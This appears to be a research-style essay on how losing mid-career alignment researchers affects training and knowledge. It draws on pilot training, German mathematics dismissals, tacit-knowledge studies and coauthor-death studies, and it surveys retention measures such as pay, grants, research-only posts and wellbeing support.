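The Air Force used to require F-16 pilots to make 250 flights before they counted as experienced, but later let commanders decide. In a simulation, dropping the minimum increased the number of newly experienced pilots by only 5 percent. This was partly because the simulated commanders still enrolled pilots in the flight-lead course after about as many flights as before. Real commanders might enroll pilots earlier, at the risk that some flight leads would not be ready.

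The redesigned training raised the number much more, by 34 percent. Pilots would learn more tactics in a cheaper training aircraft before joining a squadron, and could then start each course after fewer flights in the F-22. Lara assumed that they would be ready sooner but did not test this. Even with that assumption, they became flight leads only eight or nine months earlier, while the plan's supporters hoped for 12 to 18. Lara also warns that the results are sensitive to when pilots start these courses, and that the Air Force keeps poor data on this.

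The simulation is mildly discouraging for proposals to promote alignment researchers sooner. Dropping a formal requirement gains little if people still need as much supervision to become competent, and alignment has few formal requirements to drop. Letting newcomers learn things before they need a lead's time would help more. They can already debug experiments with help from AI agents, but it is less clear how they could practise choosing research questions without a lead.

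### Students who lost their professors

The pilot studies measure how long training takes. A study of German mathematicians gives better evidence on how trainees' careers turn out after they lose good teachers.

In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most university professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of Germany's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of 17, and David Hilbert, one of the era's leading mathematicians, told the Nazi education minister that there was really no mathematics left there. The University of Berlin lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

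Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used these dismissals to separate the effect of studying under famous professors from those professors' tendency to attract the best students. The Nazi government did not choose whom to dismiss by how their students were doing, so the dismissals changed the quality of some departments and left others alone. Waldinger followed all 690 people who took a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compared how results changed in departments with and without dismissals. He measured a department's quality by how often other researchers had cited its professors' articles from 1925 to 1932.

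The table shows Waldinger's estimates beside the average for all the students. A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differed in quality.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
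| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, each a little over half the average. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the dismissals did most harm to students whose supervisors had been highly cited. Established researchers seem to have been less vulnerable than students. *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study, found that the quality of professors' departments did not affect their output.

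Most of the dismissed professors emigrated, and many continued their careers abroad. Richard Courant, for example, left Göttingen and later founded a mathematics institute at New York University. In the terms used for alignment, this was an employer exit. Courant stayed in mathematics as a researcher and teacher, but the students in Göttingen still lost him. This weakens the argument that a move within the field does no harm, at least when the trainees can't move too.

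Waldinger's results are strong evidence that losing good teachers hurts the people they were teaching, but much weaker evidence that it shrinks the next generation. Waldinger compared students who were competing for a limited number of German professorships. When a student from Göttingen missed out on one, a student from another department could take it, so the comparison could find a large effect even if the total number of professors never changed. The same applies to space in top journals.

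The effect on trainees may depend more on who leaves than on how many leave. The technical university in Aachen lost three of its seven mathematics professors, yet the average quality of its mathematics faculty, measured by citations, rose because the three had fewer citations than the colleagues who stayed. Losing its best supervisor may therefore harm an alignment organization's trainees more than losing two average ones.

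Studies without a natural experiment of this kind also find that mentors matter. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) studied scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. Those whose mentors went on to win prizes were two to four times as likely as their peers to win a prize, join the US National Academy of Sciences or become stars of their field, according to the summary in *Mentorship, memory, and honor*. The study's models explained 34 to 44 percent of the differences in protégés' success. The mentors had not yet won their prizes, so their students did not simply benefit from a prizewinner's fame. But talented students may have recognized talented mentors early, which would produce some of the same pattern. Prizes are also a poor guide to whether someone can run an ordinary research team well.

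In *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018) examined 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedical science, who had trained both as doctoral students and as postdocs. Their postdoctoral mentors influenced their success more than their doctoral mentors did. If alignment is similar, losing a lead who supervises people in their first or second job may harm training more than losing one who mentors fellows for a few months.

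*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) measures how many doctoral students a person later supervises, which is close to the replacement ratio. Among more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry, those who had several supervisors went on to supervise more students than those who had one. A trainee with a second supervisor presumably also loses less when the first one leaves.

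### More graduates than posts

Engineering departments in the United States are the best counterexample, because they could lose a good deal of their training capacity and still fill their posts. The academic reproduction number shows how large the surplus is. *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* calculates it as

R₀ = (doctorates per year / tenured and tenure-track professors) × 20

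where 20 years is the average length of a professor's career. From 2006 to 2021 the average for all of engineering was 8.1. If the number of posts stayed the same and departures cut the number of new doctorates in half, there would still be about four graduates for every vacancy.

The range across disciplines, from 2.5 to 17.3, exaggerates the differences. Architectural engineering has the lowest figure, but it has so few professors and graduates that small changes affect the figure a lot. Environmental engineering has the highest, partly because some universities report it together with civil engineering. When *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* combines the two categories, the figure is 6.3.

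A surplus of graduates protects the number of professors better than it protects their quality. German mathematics had a surplus, with fewer than one in five of the students Waldinger studied becoming full professors, yet students still did worse when their teachers left. American universities don't treat all graduates as equally good. In 2011–2020, they hired nearly 80 percent of their new tenure-track professors from among the graduates of 20 percent of universities. Prestige probably explains some of this. But if those universities train people better, losing their professors would do far more damage than one would expect from the average reproduction number.

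### Which case alignment resembles

The reproduction number doesn't show which case alignment resembles. In the growth model, a lead who stays ten years and brings in 0.5 to 1.5 newcomers a year brings in 5 to 15 in total, about the same as an engineering professor. The important difference is that alignment's senior posts are going unfilled, while a university that loses a professor has many qualified applicants.

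The answer also differs between employers. Small technical organizations that have money but no free supervisors resemble the squadrons. Some larger organizations told MATS that they could supervise more people but weren't allowed to hire them, so they are more like universities. If a lead leaves one of these, the remaining leads may be able to take over the trainees, and the organization might hire as many juniors as before. Fellowships also seem to have spare mentoring capacity, judging by the falling number of fellows per mentor at MATS. There are no published figures for how much of the field's junior hiring each kind of employer does, so it is hard to say how much training the field would lose.

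How much departures slow training depends heavily on whether the remaining leads have spare capacity. Suppose ten leads can each supervise five people. If they have 35 trainees, two leads can leave and the other eight can still supervise everyone. If they have 50, the same two departures leave ten trainees without a supervisor. Employers' complaints in late 2025 suggest that many small organizations are closer to the second situation, but a count of how many people each lead supervises and how many more they could take on would be much better evidence.

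The comparison with fighter squadrons is inexact in several ways. Flight leads slow their wingmen's training mainly by using flights that the wingmen need. Alignment leads don't compete with their trainees for a fixed number of experiments in the same way, and an organization can often buy more computing time. Wingmen must also be supervised when they fly, whereas a research lead can meet a trainee every two weeks instead of every week. The trainee may learn less, but the organization doesn't have to stop training anyone.

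Unlike the Air Force, which keeps sending newcomers to squadrons that are short of flight leads, an alignment organization can stop hiring. The employers MATS interviewed already turn down promising juniors when nobody has time to supervise them. A shortage of leads would then reduce hiring more than it slowed the progress of juniors already there. Reduced hiring is worse for the supply of future leads. In the squadron arithmetic, 100 pilots still produced 19 newly experienced ones a year as flight leads became scarcer, but an organization that stops hiring juniors gets no new leads from the ones it turns away.

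The German dismissals were also much more disruptive than ordinary resignations. The worst-hit departments lost several professors at once, without notice. Their posts often stayed empty for years because a university could not appoint a successor until the dismissed professor gave up their pension rights. An alignment lead who resigns can usually hand over trainees first, and may be able to keep advising them. Waldinger's results apply better to cases like OpenAI in 2024, when nearly half the people working on long-term risks left within a few months. Even then, those who stayed could look for supervisors at other companies, such as Anthropic, which was hiring.

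The Air Force's plan to use the Guard and Reserve may be the most useful idea for alignment. A minority of newcomers would train in squadrons full of experienced pilots, although Taylor and colleagues warned that these squadrons would need extra flying hours and, at least for a time, extra supervisors. Some large AI companies now limit headcount but have supervisors with spare time. If a fellowship programme or a nonprofit paid the salaries, these supervisors could train people their own employer can't hire. Programmes like MATS already do this for a few months at a time. Extending the training to a year or two would be harder, because companies would have to give outsiders access to confidential work, but trainees would get something closer to the supervision a first job provides.

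## What leaves with an experienced researcher

The growth model treats researchers with the same years of experience as interchangeable, so it records no loss when one replaces another. In practice, the replacement may spend months working out things the previous person knew, and the team may never recover some of that knowledge.

A team can lose experience without shrinking. If three people with five years in alignment leave a team of ten and three former fellows replace them, the team becomes worse at deciding what to work on and at noticing when a result is wrong. Its juniors also have fewer experienced colleagues to learn from.

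### Skill, taste, failed attempts and relationships

A replacement may lack at least four things: craft skill, research taste, knowledge of failed attempts, and working relationships.

Craft skill is the ability to get experiments to work and to notice when they haven't. Interpretability researchers, for example, use probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. If a probe detects lies with 99 percent accuracy, an experienced researcher will suspect that it has only learned to recognize the wording of the prompts. A newcomer may need weeks to discover this, but an experienced colleague can explain it in five minutes.

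Research taste takes a long time to acquire. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, notes in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that it is hard to practise deliberately. Properly testing a research idea means carrying it out, which is slow. Someone who finishes three projects a year sees how only fifteen choices turn out in five years. Researchers also need taste within a project, for instance to decide whether a model's odd answer is a clue or noise. A mentor can speed up the learning. A junior researcher guesses which of several experiments will be informative, compares the guess with the mentor's, and gets some feedback without spending months on each experiment.

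Knowledge of failed attempts is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a team spends four months on a method for catching deceptive answers, finds that it works on only one family of models, and moves on without writing it up. The next person to have the same idea will repeat the four months of work unless somebody remembers the result.

Experienced researchers learn through working relationships whom to ask and whose opinion to trust. A lead who has worked with someone at another laboratory for years can send them a rough draft and get a frank answer the same day. When a well-connected researcher leaves the field, the people they supervised may also lose a reference that employers would have believed.

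An experienced hire from another alignment organization brings craft skill and taste, but has few relationships on the new team and doesn't know what it has already tried. A good machine learning engineer from outside the field may bring only the craft skill.

### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, introduced the idea that scientists depend on tacit knowledge. People know more than they can put into words. Most can ride a bicycle, for example, but few can explain how. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two sociologists of technology, define tacit knowledge as "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", according to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. This includes knowledge that could be written down but hasn't been, which organizations can try to record.

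The best-known study of tacit knowledge in science, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), followed the spread of a new kind of gas laser to seven British laboratories after a Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970. Anyone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned people with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked with one.

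In a later interview with Physics Today, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins described one detail that the articles had not conveyed. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire has a high inductance, so it resists sudden changes in current. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the heavy capacitor close to the electrode. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and their laser didn't work.

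Some laboratories held information back from competitors, usually by answering questions without volunteering anything. But often the people with working lasers didn't know which features mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and was led to believe it had to machine them very precisely, which it couldn't do. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins estimated that the first laboratory could have saved about six months and £2,000 by talking to the others.

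An expert who knows that a wire must be short can write that down, and much of what alignment researchers know can probably be written down in the same way. But an expert who has always mounted the capacitor near the electrode, without knowing that its position matters, has no reason to mention it. A departing researcher who tries to write everything down will therefore leave out some of what their successor needs.

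Passing on knowledge in person also takes experts' time. One of the laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted the development programme for a year. Mentoring capacity in alignment is limited for much the same reason.

Some knowledge may belong to a group more than to any one person. According to Taber's (2013) review of a later book by Collins, Collins came to see an important form of tacit knowledge as collective. If he is right, a team can lose one member and keep most of what it knows, but it may lose much of that knowledge when an employer breaks it up, even if every member stays in the field. OpenAI's Superalignment team could be an example.

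MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether people could forget how to design nuclear weapons. Their study (reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former weapons laboratory staff and on the history of several bomb programmes. By April 1943, physicists had essentially worked out the physics of an atomic bomb, and the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, partly because turning known physics into a working bomb was much harder than the physicists had expected.

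Copying the bomb was hard too. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in the newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. American designers told them in the 1990s that even computer programs of up to a million lines still needed human judgment. No more than a few dozen people in the United States had full experience of design, and the number was falling fast. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if nobody designed or built a nuclear weapon for about two generations, later scientists would have to reinvent much of the work.

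The Soviet case isn't a clean test, because the country also had to produce plutonium after a devastating war. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a later programme would know the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. It could also borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military technology, and it might find an easier route to a crude weapon. Alignment can borrow even more, since most of its craft skill comes from machine learning.

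One resignation is very different from a gap of two generations, because colleagues may remain who can teach what the departing researcher knew. If one of the four people who understand a method leaves, the field has less capacity, but the other three can still teach the method. If the only person who understands it leaves, somebody has to work it out again. Some methods may well depend on one or two people, because the field is small and its researchers are spread over many topics, and a count of departures won't show which methods those are.

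### How much colleagues lose

The harm a resignation does to the people who stay is hard to measure, because a researcher may resign when a project is already failing. Economists have therefore studied the unexpected deaths of collaborators, since their timing is unrelated to how well the survivors' work was going.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists in the United States who died suddenly while still active in research. On average, they died at 57 and had 47 coauthors. The study compared these coauthors with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors were still alive. After the death, the coauthors' output, weighted by how often the journals they published in are cited, fell 5 to 8 percent. The drop became clear after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering.

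Interrupted projects can't explain much of this, because the average coauthor had last published with the star nine years earlier. Losing the star's influence over funding doesn't seem to explain it either, since coauthors of stars with close ties to the main funding agency did no worse than the rest. Coauthors who worked on topics similar to the star's lost the most, so Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the survivors had lost a source of ideas.

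Across 47 coauthors, a loss of 5 to 8 percent adds up to the yearly output of two to four of them, on top of the loss of the star's own work.

Si and Wang (2026), in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, used the deaths of 63 eminent life scientists to study how such a loss affects different collaborators. They measured how similar two collaborators' expertise was from the journals each had published in. Only those closest in expertise to the deceased scientist produced significantly less high-quality work afterwards. The number of papers fell for both the closest and the most distant collaborators, and fell least for those in between. A plausible explanation is that close collaborators lose someone who improves their ideas, while distant ones lose a skill they don't have themselves. Losing one of several interpretability researchers might therefore affect an interpretability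 team differently from losing its only statistician.

Most researchers aren't stars, so a study of ordinary inventors is more relevant. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, then compared the two inventors' collaborators. Eight years after a death, the surviving collaborators earned 4 percent less than the comparison group and had 15 percent fewer patents, weighted by citations.

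The loss was greater for pairs who had worked together a lot, and most of it was in patents that the two would have produced together. Tests by Jaravel and colleagues fit better with the idea that two people become more productive together over several joint projects than with the idea that some pairs were well suited from the start. A replacement with the same skills therefore can't make up for the loss at once, because the survivor has to build a new working relationship.

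The study's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much output is lost beyond that of the people who leave. Each inventor who died had about three collaborators in the study. A 15 percent loss for each collaborator adds up to 45 percent of one collaborator's output. If the inventors had been about as productive as their collaborators, ten deaths would reduce output as much as removing 14 or 15 people whose absence affected nobody else. The growth model counts lost future leads, so this lost research adds to its losses.

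The damage seems limited to close collaborators. Jaravel and colleagues found no comparable effect on inventors who worked for the same employer but had never shared a patent with the person who died. The German physicists, chemists and mathematicians in Waldinger's companion study did not become less productive after the Nazis dismissed their colleagues, even very eminent ones. In an alignment team of six, however, nearly everyone is a close collaborator.

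Employers can sometimes limit the damage. In *Filling the Gap* (2026), Poege, Gaessler and colleagues studied 845 inventors in Germany who died unexpectedly and about 3,500 people who had patented with them. Those who lost a collaborator at another organization produced 8 percent fewer patents over the next eight years, or 14 percent fewer when weighted by quality. The effect was close to zero for those who lost a collaborator at their own organization.

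The average effect combines very different results across employers. Inventors who lost an internal collaborator did much worse at companies that were poor at managing knowledge and at hiring, but slightly better than before at companies that were good at both, partly because they worked with new people. Even the best efforts did not fully make up for the loss of a highly productive colleague. Poege and colleagues call their evidence on these mechanisms indicative, and companies that manage knowledge well may also be better run in other ways. A small alignment nonprofit that keeps few records and takes months to fill a post probably resembles the weaker companies.

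A single resignation should usually do less damage than these figures for deaths imply, because the person can still hand over notes and answer questions. A group resignation could do more, because the remaining researchers lose several colleagues at once instead of one.

Bankruptcy is a closer comparison for an employer closing a team. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that after a company failed, inventors who had depended on teamwork produced fewer and lower-impact patents. But former collaborators often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. The group that left OpenAI to start Anthropic may have kept much of its shared experience this way, whereas people who scatter across several employers have to build new working relationships.

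### Whether mid-career departures cost as much

The stars in *Superstar Extinction* had published 139 papers on average, so their deaths are weak evidence about the effect of losing someone with five years' experience. A study of how losses vary with age is more helpful, and it suggests that losing established people doesn't always do the most harm.

Esposito (2024), in *Knowledge Transmission Within and Across Age Groups of Inventors*, used 13,305 premature deaths to compare inventors who lost a collaborator under 45 with those who lost one aged 45 to 59. Esposito calls the younger group "early-career", but it includes most people who would count as mid-career in alignment. Inventors who lost a younger collaborator later produced about 9 percent fewer patents a year than those who lost an older one, and 13 percent fewer highly cited patents. Among pairs who had patented together repeatedly,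 the gap in total patents was 16 percent.

Losing a collaborator aged 30 to 44 did the most damage. Losing one in their twenties did no more damage than losing one aged 45 to 59, perhaps because the younger collaborators had not yet learned enough to pass on. Inventors in their thirties were the most affected by a loss. When knowledge passed between age groups, more of it went from younger inventors to older ones than the other way round.

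The likely reason is that inventors in their thirties and early forties know more about recent ideas. Esposito measured this by the age of the earlier patents they cited and by how many other inventors had built on the same patents. Controlling for both reduced the difference between younger and older collaborators by about a quarter, and it was no longer statistically significant. This is limited support, because most of the difference remained and the test used about a quarter fewer observations. A comparison of more than 120 fields, described in UCLA Anderson Review, provides better support. Losing a younger collaborator was more harmful in fields where inventors cited mostly recent patents.

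Alignment is a fast-moving field, and many of its mid-career researchers are about 30. If Esposito's results carry over, their exits would be a serious loss to the field. But patents are granted for a different kind of work than alignment research, and Esposito expects the pattern might not hold among scientists, because senior scientists have more power to keep new ideas out. A 40-year-old inventor may also have fifteen years of experience, so the study can't show whether someone in their fourth year matters more or less than someone in their eighth.

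The harm also took years to appear. The difference between the effects of losing a younger and an older collaborator became statistically clear only after about seven years and was largest after ten to twelve. Someone who expects general AI by 2029 can largely ignore such slow losses, but not the immediate disruption to a project.

Fast change has another consequence, because old know-how loses value and newcomers have less to catch up on. A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a researcher gains one unit of know-how each year, and everything learned earlier loses a fixed share of its value every year. After n years, with a yearly loss of δ, their stock is

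K(n) = [1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ] / δ

The rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how quickly alignment know-how goes out of date.

| Value lost each year | Know-how after 2 years | Know-how after 6 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

If half of what researchers know goes out of date every year, someone with two years' experience has almost as much useful knowledge as someone with six. A departure may then hurt a lot at first, because the junior replacement isn't yet up to date, as the person who left was, but the gap closes within a year or two. It takes much longer to close if know-how lasts.

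Different parts of a researcher's experience probably lose value at different rates. Skills that depend on particular tools go out of date quickly, especially now that coding agents do much of the debugging. Memories of failed attempts can become harmful, because a method that failed on a 2024 model may work on a current one, and a researcher who remembers the failure may discourage others from trying it. Relationships keep their value as long as people stay in touch.

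Taste probably lasts longer than either of these. Knowing that an impressive result often has a boring explanation was useful five years ago and still is. But taste also includes a sense of which problems matter, and someone who developed that sense on much weaker models may now be wrong. If leading depends mostly on the durable part of taste, experienced researchers are harder to replace than the field's rapid change would suggest. That seems more likely than not, but no study has tested it.

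### When turnover helps

A departure can make room for other people's ideas. "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?", a follow-up to the superstar study, examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died early. As in the earlier study, the scientists' former collaborators published less in those subfields afterwards. But researchers who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. Many of them were new to the subfield. The paper's explanation is that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure.

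An experienced researcher's exit can therefore help the field even though it hurts collaborators. Alignment may also have dominant figures, since many of its organizations grew around a founder's agenda. If one such figure stepped back, outsiders might try approaches they had thought nobody would fund or take seriously.

But this is a poor argument for being relaxed about mid-career exits. A researcher in year five rarely decides what others can publish or which projects get funding, so their leaving doesn't remove that kind of obstacle. They are more likely to be among those who would bring in a different approach if an eminent figure left. The newcomers in the life sciences also came from a very large pool of trained scientists who could already run their own laboratories, and alignment doesn't have such a pool.

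Older and younger researchers may also contribute different things. Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* reports on a study of more than 12 million scientists between 1960 and 2020. As they aged, they tended to make more new connections between existing ideas but produced less work that changed the direction of their field. If no one ever left a field, its researchers might become less willing to abandon old assumptions. But these changes happen over a whole career, so they are barely relevant to whether to keep someone between years three and eight.

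Turnover between employers has a clearer benefit. Four of the twelve knowledge transfers that Collins mapped between laser laboratories involved a long-term move of staff. A researcher who changes alignment organizations can teach new colleagues methods that they would have struggled to learn from a paper. The old team loses a member, but others there may still know the methods, and more people in the field then know them than before.

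The effect of a departure also depends on who leaves. In the German study, inventors could become more productive after losing a weak colleague at their own company. An alignment team might likewise benefit from losing someone who takes up a lot of the lead's time and keeps choosing unproductive projects. The average harm from a departure is therefore a poor guide to whether an organization should try to prevent a particular one.

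### What organizations can write down

Better records can reduce the cost of a departure, though they help much more with some kinds of experience than with others.

Shared code can preserve a good deal of craft skill. When a team keeps its experiments in a working codebase, newcomers benefit from the fixes already in it without having to know why each one is necessary. Buying a finished laser had the same advantage over building one from a circuit diagram, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. But someone who doesn't understand why the code works may break it when they adapt it to a new model. Similarly, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi, Iraq's nuclear programme bought key equipment but still needed time to learn how to use it.

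Failed attempts are the easiest to record. A write-up that takes a week and would save another team four months is worth doing if there is more than about a 6 percent chance that such a team finds it in time. A useful note would give the model, the data and the exact reason for stopping, so that a later reader can judge whether the reason still holds. A note with only "We tried this and it didn't work" is much less useful, and could discourage people from trying something that now works.

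A departing researcher has little personal incentive to write a note on what failed, because it would save someone else's time. The company may also refuse to publish the note, since it would help competitors too. Even an internal record would help the researcher's successor, though, without revealing anything to competitors.

Taste is harder to record, but people have tried. The *Research Taste* page on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers post, collects their advice on the subject. It includes Ethan Perez's tips for empirical research and Thomas Kwa's research journal. A journal might teach more than a list of tips if it records decisions before the author knows how they turned out. Readers can then guess what to do next and compare their guess with the author's choice, somewhat as they would with a mentor. But they can't ask why the author rejected an alternative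 that the journal doesn't mention.

Records preserve very little of a working relationship. A departing lead can introduce and recommend a successor to people at other organizations, but the successor still has to earn their trust. It is safer for two people to share important relationships and projects from the start. This slows the team in the short run, because two people spend time on what one could have done, and a team already short of leads will find it hard to spare the time.

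The laser study suggests a better way to hand over work than asking the departing researcher to write down what they know. While the researcher is still there, the successor could repeat one of the team's experiments from the existing notes and write down every point where they get stuck. This would expose details that, like the short wire, the expert would never have thought to mention. It takes perhaps two or three weeks, so it fits within an ordinary notice period if the organization has already chosen a successor. If it hasn't, another team member can do it.

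Even very good instructions seem to leave questions. Collins mentions one unusually detailed article on building the laser, with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that decided to follow it began by telephoning the authors to check that the tolerances were right. After the call, it changed the material for the electrodes and hired another firm to make them. Alignment organizations could make such calls possible by paying former researchers for a few hours of advice a month, at least until their successors have finished a project of their own.

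## How organizations have tried to keep mid-career researchers

A retention measure has to fit the reason a person is leaving. A higher salary, for example, does little for someone who can't work with their manager. Alignment organizations offer many retention measures, but none seems to have published a test of whether they reduce departures. The best measurements of such effects come from the US military, which for decades has offered pilots bonuses to stay and has repeatedly commissioned studies of whether the bonuses are worth the money.

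### Better-paid work elsewhere

AI companies pay their researchers partly in equity, which usually vests over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested part. This is a strong incentive to stay while the company's value is rising. It weakens once employees can sell their shares, because some will no longer need a salary. Equity did not prevent the departures from OpenAI in 2024. It may have persuaded others to stay, but outsiders can't tell how many.

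Nonprofits have no equity to offer, so they have to compete through salaries. METR's top salary, for example, is $503,000, but nobody has published figures on whether its staff stay longer than those at lower-paying nonprofits.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the civil service, and it adds a "technical talent allowance" to its researchers' base salaries. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, an AISI job advertisement reposted by IT Jobs Watch, lists pay of £145,000 at the highest level, made up of £68,770 in base salary and a £76,230 allowance. According to AISI's *Careers* page, the institute also contributes 28.97 percent of base salary to a pension. At the highest level that is about £20,000 a year, less than half of what it would be if the percentage applied to full pay.

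For comparison, The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a permanent post in fundamental research at £96,000 to £115,000. AISI's highest pay is about a quarter more than the top of that range, but well under half of METR's. AISI's pay may be enough to keep people who would otherwise work elsewhere in British public research, but probably not people with offers from AI companies. AISI's careers page includes praise from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it lists as AISI's former chief scientist and former research director. Two departures are too few to establish a turnover rate, and pay may have had nothing to do with either.

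When one alignment employer raises pay to stop people joining another, the field mostly pays more for the same researchers. Higher pay adds to the supply of leads only if it keeps people who would otherwise have taken jobs outside the field.

### Funding that runs out

Some researchers lose their income without anyone deciding that they should leave. About three quarters of MATS fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months, after which they need another grant or a job. When MATS followed up with 18 fellows five months after an earlier round of extensions, about a third were doing independent research and three were unemployed. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of jobs.

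Independent mid-career researchers face the same cycle. Suppose each application takes three weeks to prepare and has a 90 percent chance of success. Someone on six-month grants has to renew three times to stay funded for two years, so they have only a 73 percent chance of lasting that long (0.9³), even though every funder probably likes their work. They also spend six weeks a year on applications, compared with a week and a half on two-year grants.

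Longer grants would reduce both losses, but no funder seems to have compared how long people on short and long grants stay in the field. Even two-year grants may not remove the insecurity. Postdoctoral researchers usually have contracts of a year or more, and in a *Nature* survey of 7,600 of them, 51 percent had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. That is slightly more than the 45 percent in Spencer Greenberg's survey who had considered cutting back or leaving.

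Funders have good reason to prefer short grants, because they can stop paying for work that isn't going well. One compromise is to review a two-year grant every year and, if the work is good, extend it by another year. A researcher whose grant isn't extended would still have a year to find something else. This suits mid-career researchers better than newcomers, because they have several years of work for a funder to judge.

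### Jobs that turn into management

A good researcher who doesn't want to manage people may have no way to advance after year six. An employer can respond by creating senior research posts without management duties. John Schulman moved from OpenAI to Anthropic partly to return to hands-on technical work, which suggests that some very senior people want such posts. No alignment organization seems to have reported whether offering these posts helps keep researchers.

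The US Air Force has considered a similar change. Its officers normally must prepare for leadership as their careers advance, which takes time away from flying. RAND studied two alternatives in 2018 (Air Force Times, 2018). One was to make about 1,000 of the nearly 13,000 pilots warrant officers, a lower rank whose pay stops rising at about a captain's level. RAND concluded this would save money at first but hurt retention. The other was a technical track in which commissioned officers would concentrate on flying, and RAND thought this might help. If alignment is similar, a research-only post will keep people only when its pay and standing match a manager's.

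Researchers who take research-only posts stay in the field but don't direct teams, so the growth model would count them as lost to the supply of leads. They can still answer juniors' questions and supervise one or two people, and the field would lose that help if they left. But an organization that moves all its best researchers into these posts will still have nobody to run its teams.

Other people like being around research more than doing it. Daniel Filan finished a doctorate in AI at Berkeley, decided against a research career, and became a research manager at MATS. The job is mostly talking to fellows and their mentors, keeping projects moving and helping them communicate with each other. Filan has also helped choose mentors and co-written a paper with a fellow. If the job hadn't existed, the field might have lost someone with years of relevant training. MATS also has senior research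 managers, who lead three or four others, so there is some room for promotion.

These posts can help researchers as well. MATS fellows estimated that research management helped them get 18 percent more done on average. Filan points out that with about six fellows per manager, the gain is roughly the output of one extra fellow. Filan considers it plausible but not obvious that the estimate can be taken at face value. Fellows are guessing what they would have done without help, and they might feel awkward giving a low number to a programme that supported them. The figure also comes from people at the start of their careers, who probably need more help with planning than someone in year five.

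### Strain and life outside work

The most direct remedy for people who are worn out is less work. Someone with a 20 percent chance of leaving each year stays five years on average. On a four-day week, they would have to stay 6.25 years to do the same amount of work, so the shorter week increases their total work if it reduces their yearly chance of leaving to below 16 percent. That seems achievable for someone close to burnout, but there is no data from alignment organizations on whether it happens.

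There is little information on sabbaticals either. AISI gives its staff at least 25 days of annual leave, five days for learning and three for volunteering, but its page doesn't list a sabbatical. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sabbaticals for Pilots?*, a 2026 US bill would give military aviators more flexible careers. It would extend a trial programme to 2031, shorten the minimum commitment from four years to one, and let aviators move into staff or non-combat jobs. It would also double the programme's largest cash bonus to $100,000, so any effect of the flexibility would be hard to separate from that of the money.

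Choice of location matters more in mid-career, when people are more likely to have working partners or children at school. Much of the field works in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it is easy to share an office, a house and a social life with other people in AI safety. Some people like this, and others find they can never get away from work. AISI lets staff work in London or six other British cities, and work from home for part of the week. The Air Force similarly gave aviators more choice of base and assignment when it extended its bonuses in 2023 (Fortune, 2023).

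But remote work makes it harder to pass on tacit knowledge. A lead who moves from London to Edinburgh to be near family can still review results by video, but won't notice that a colleague in the office has been stuck on the same error all morning. The organization is still much better off than if the lead had left.

Rethink Wellbeing runs the best-known mental-health programme for people in these fields, which consists of peer-guided groups based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Its operations lead wrote in 2026 that participants in earlier groups appeared to gain four to eight productive hours a week, or 10 to 20 percent of a 40-hour week. Julian Hazell estimates that mental-health problems reduce the output of the whole AI safety workforce by less, 6 to 7 percent. Both figures can be right, because people who join such a group have more to regain than the average person.

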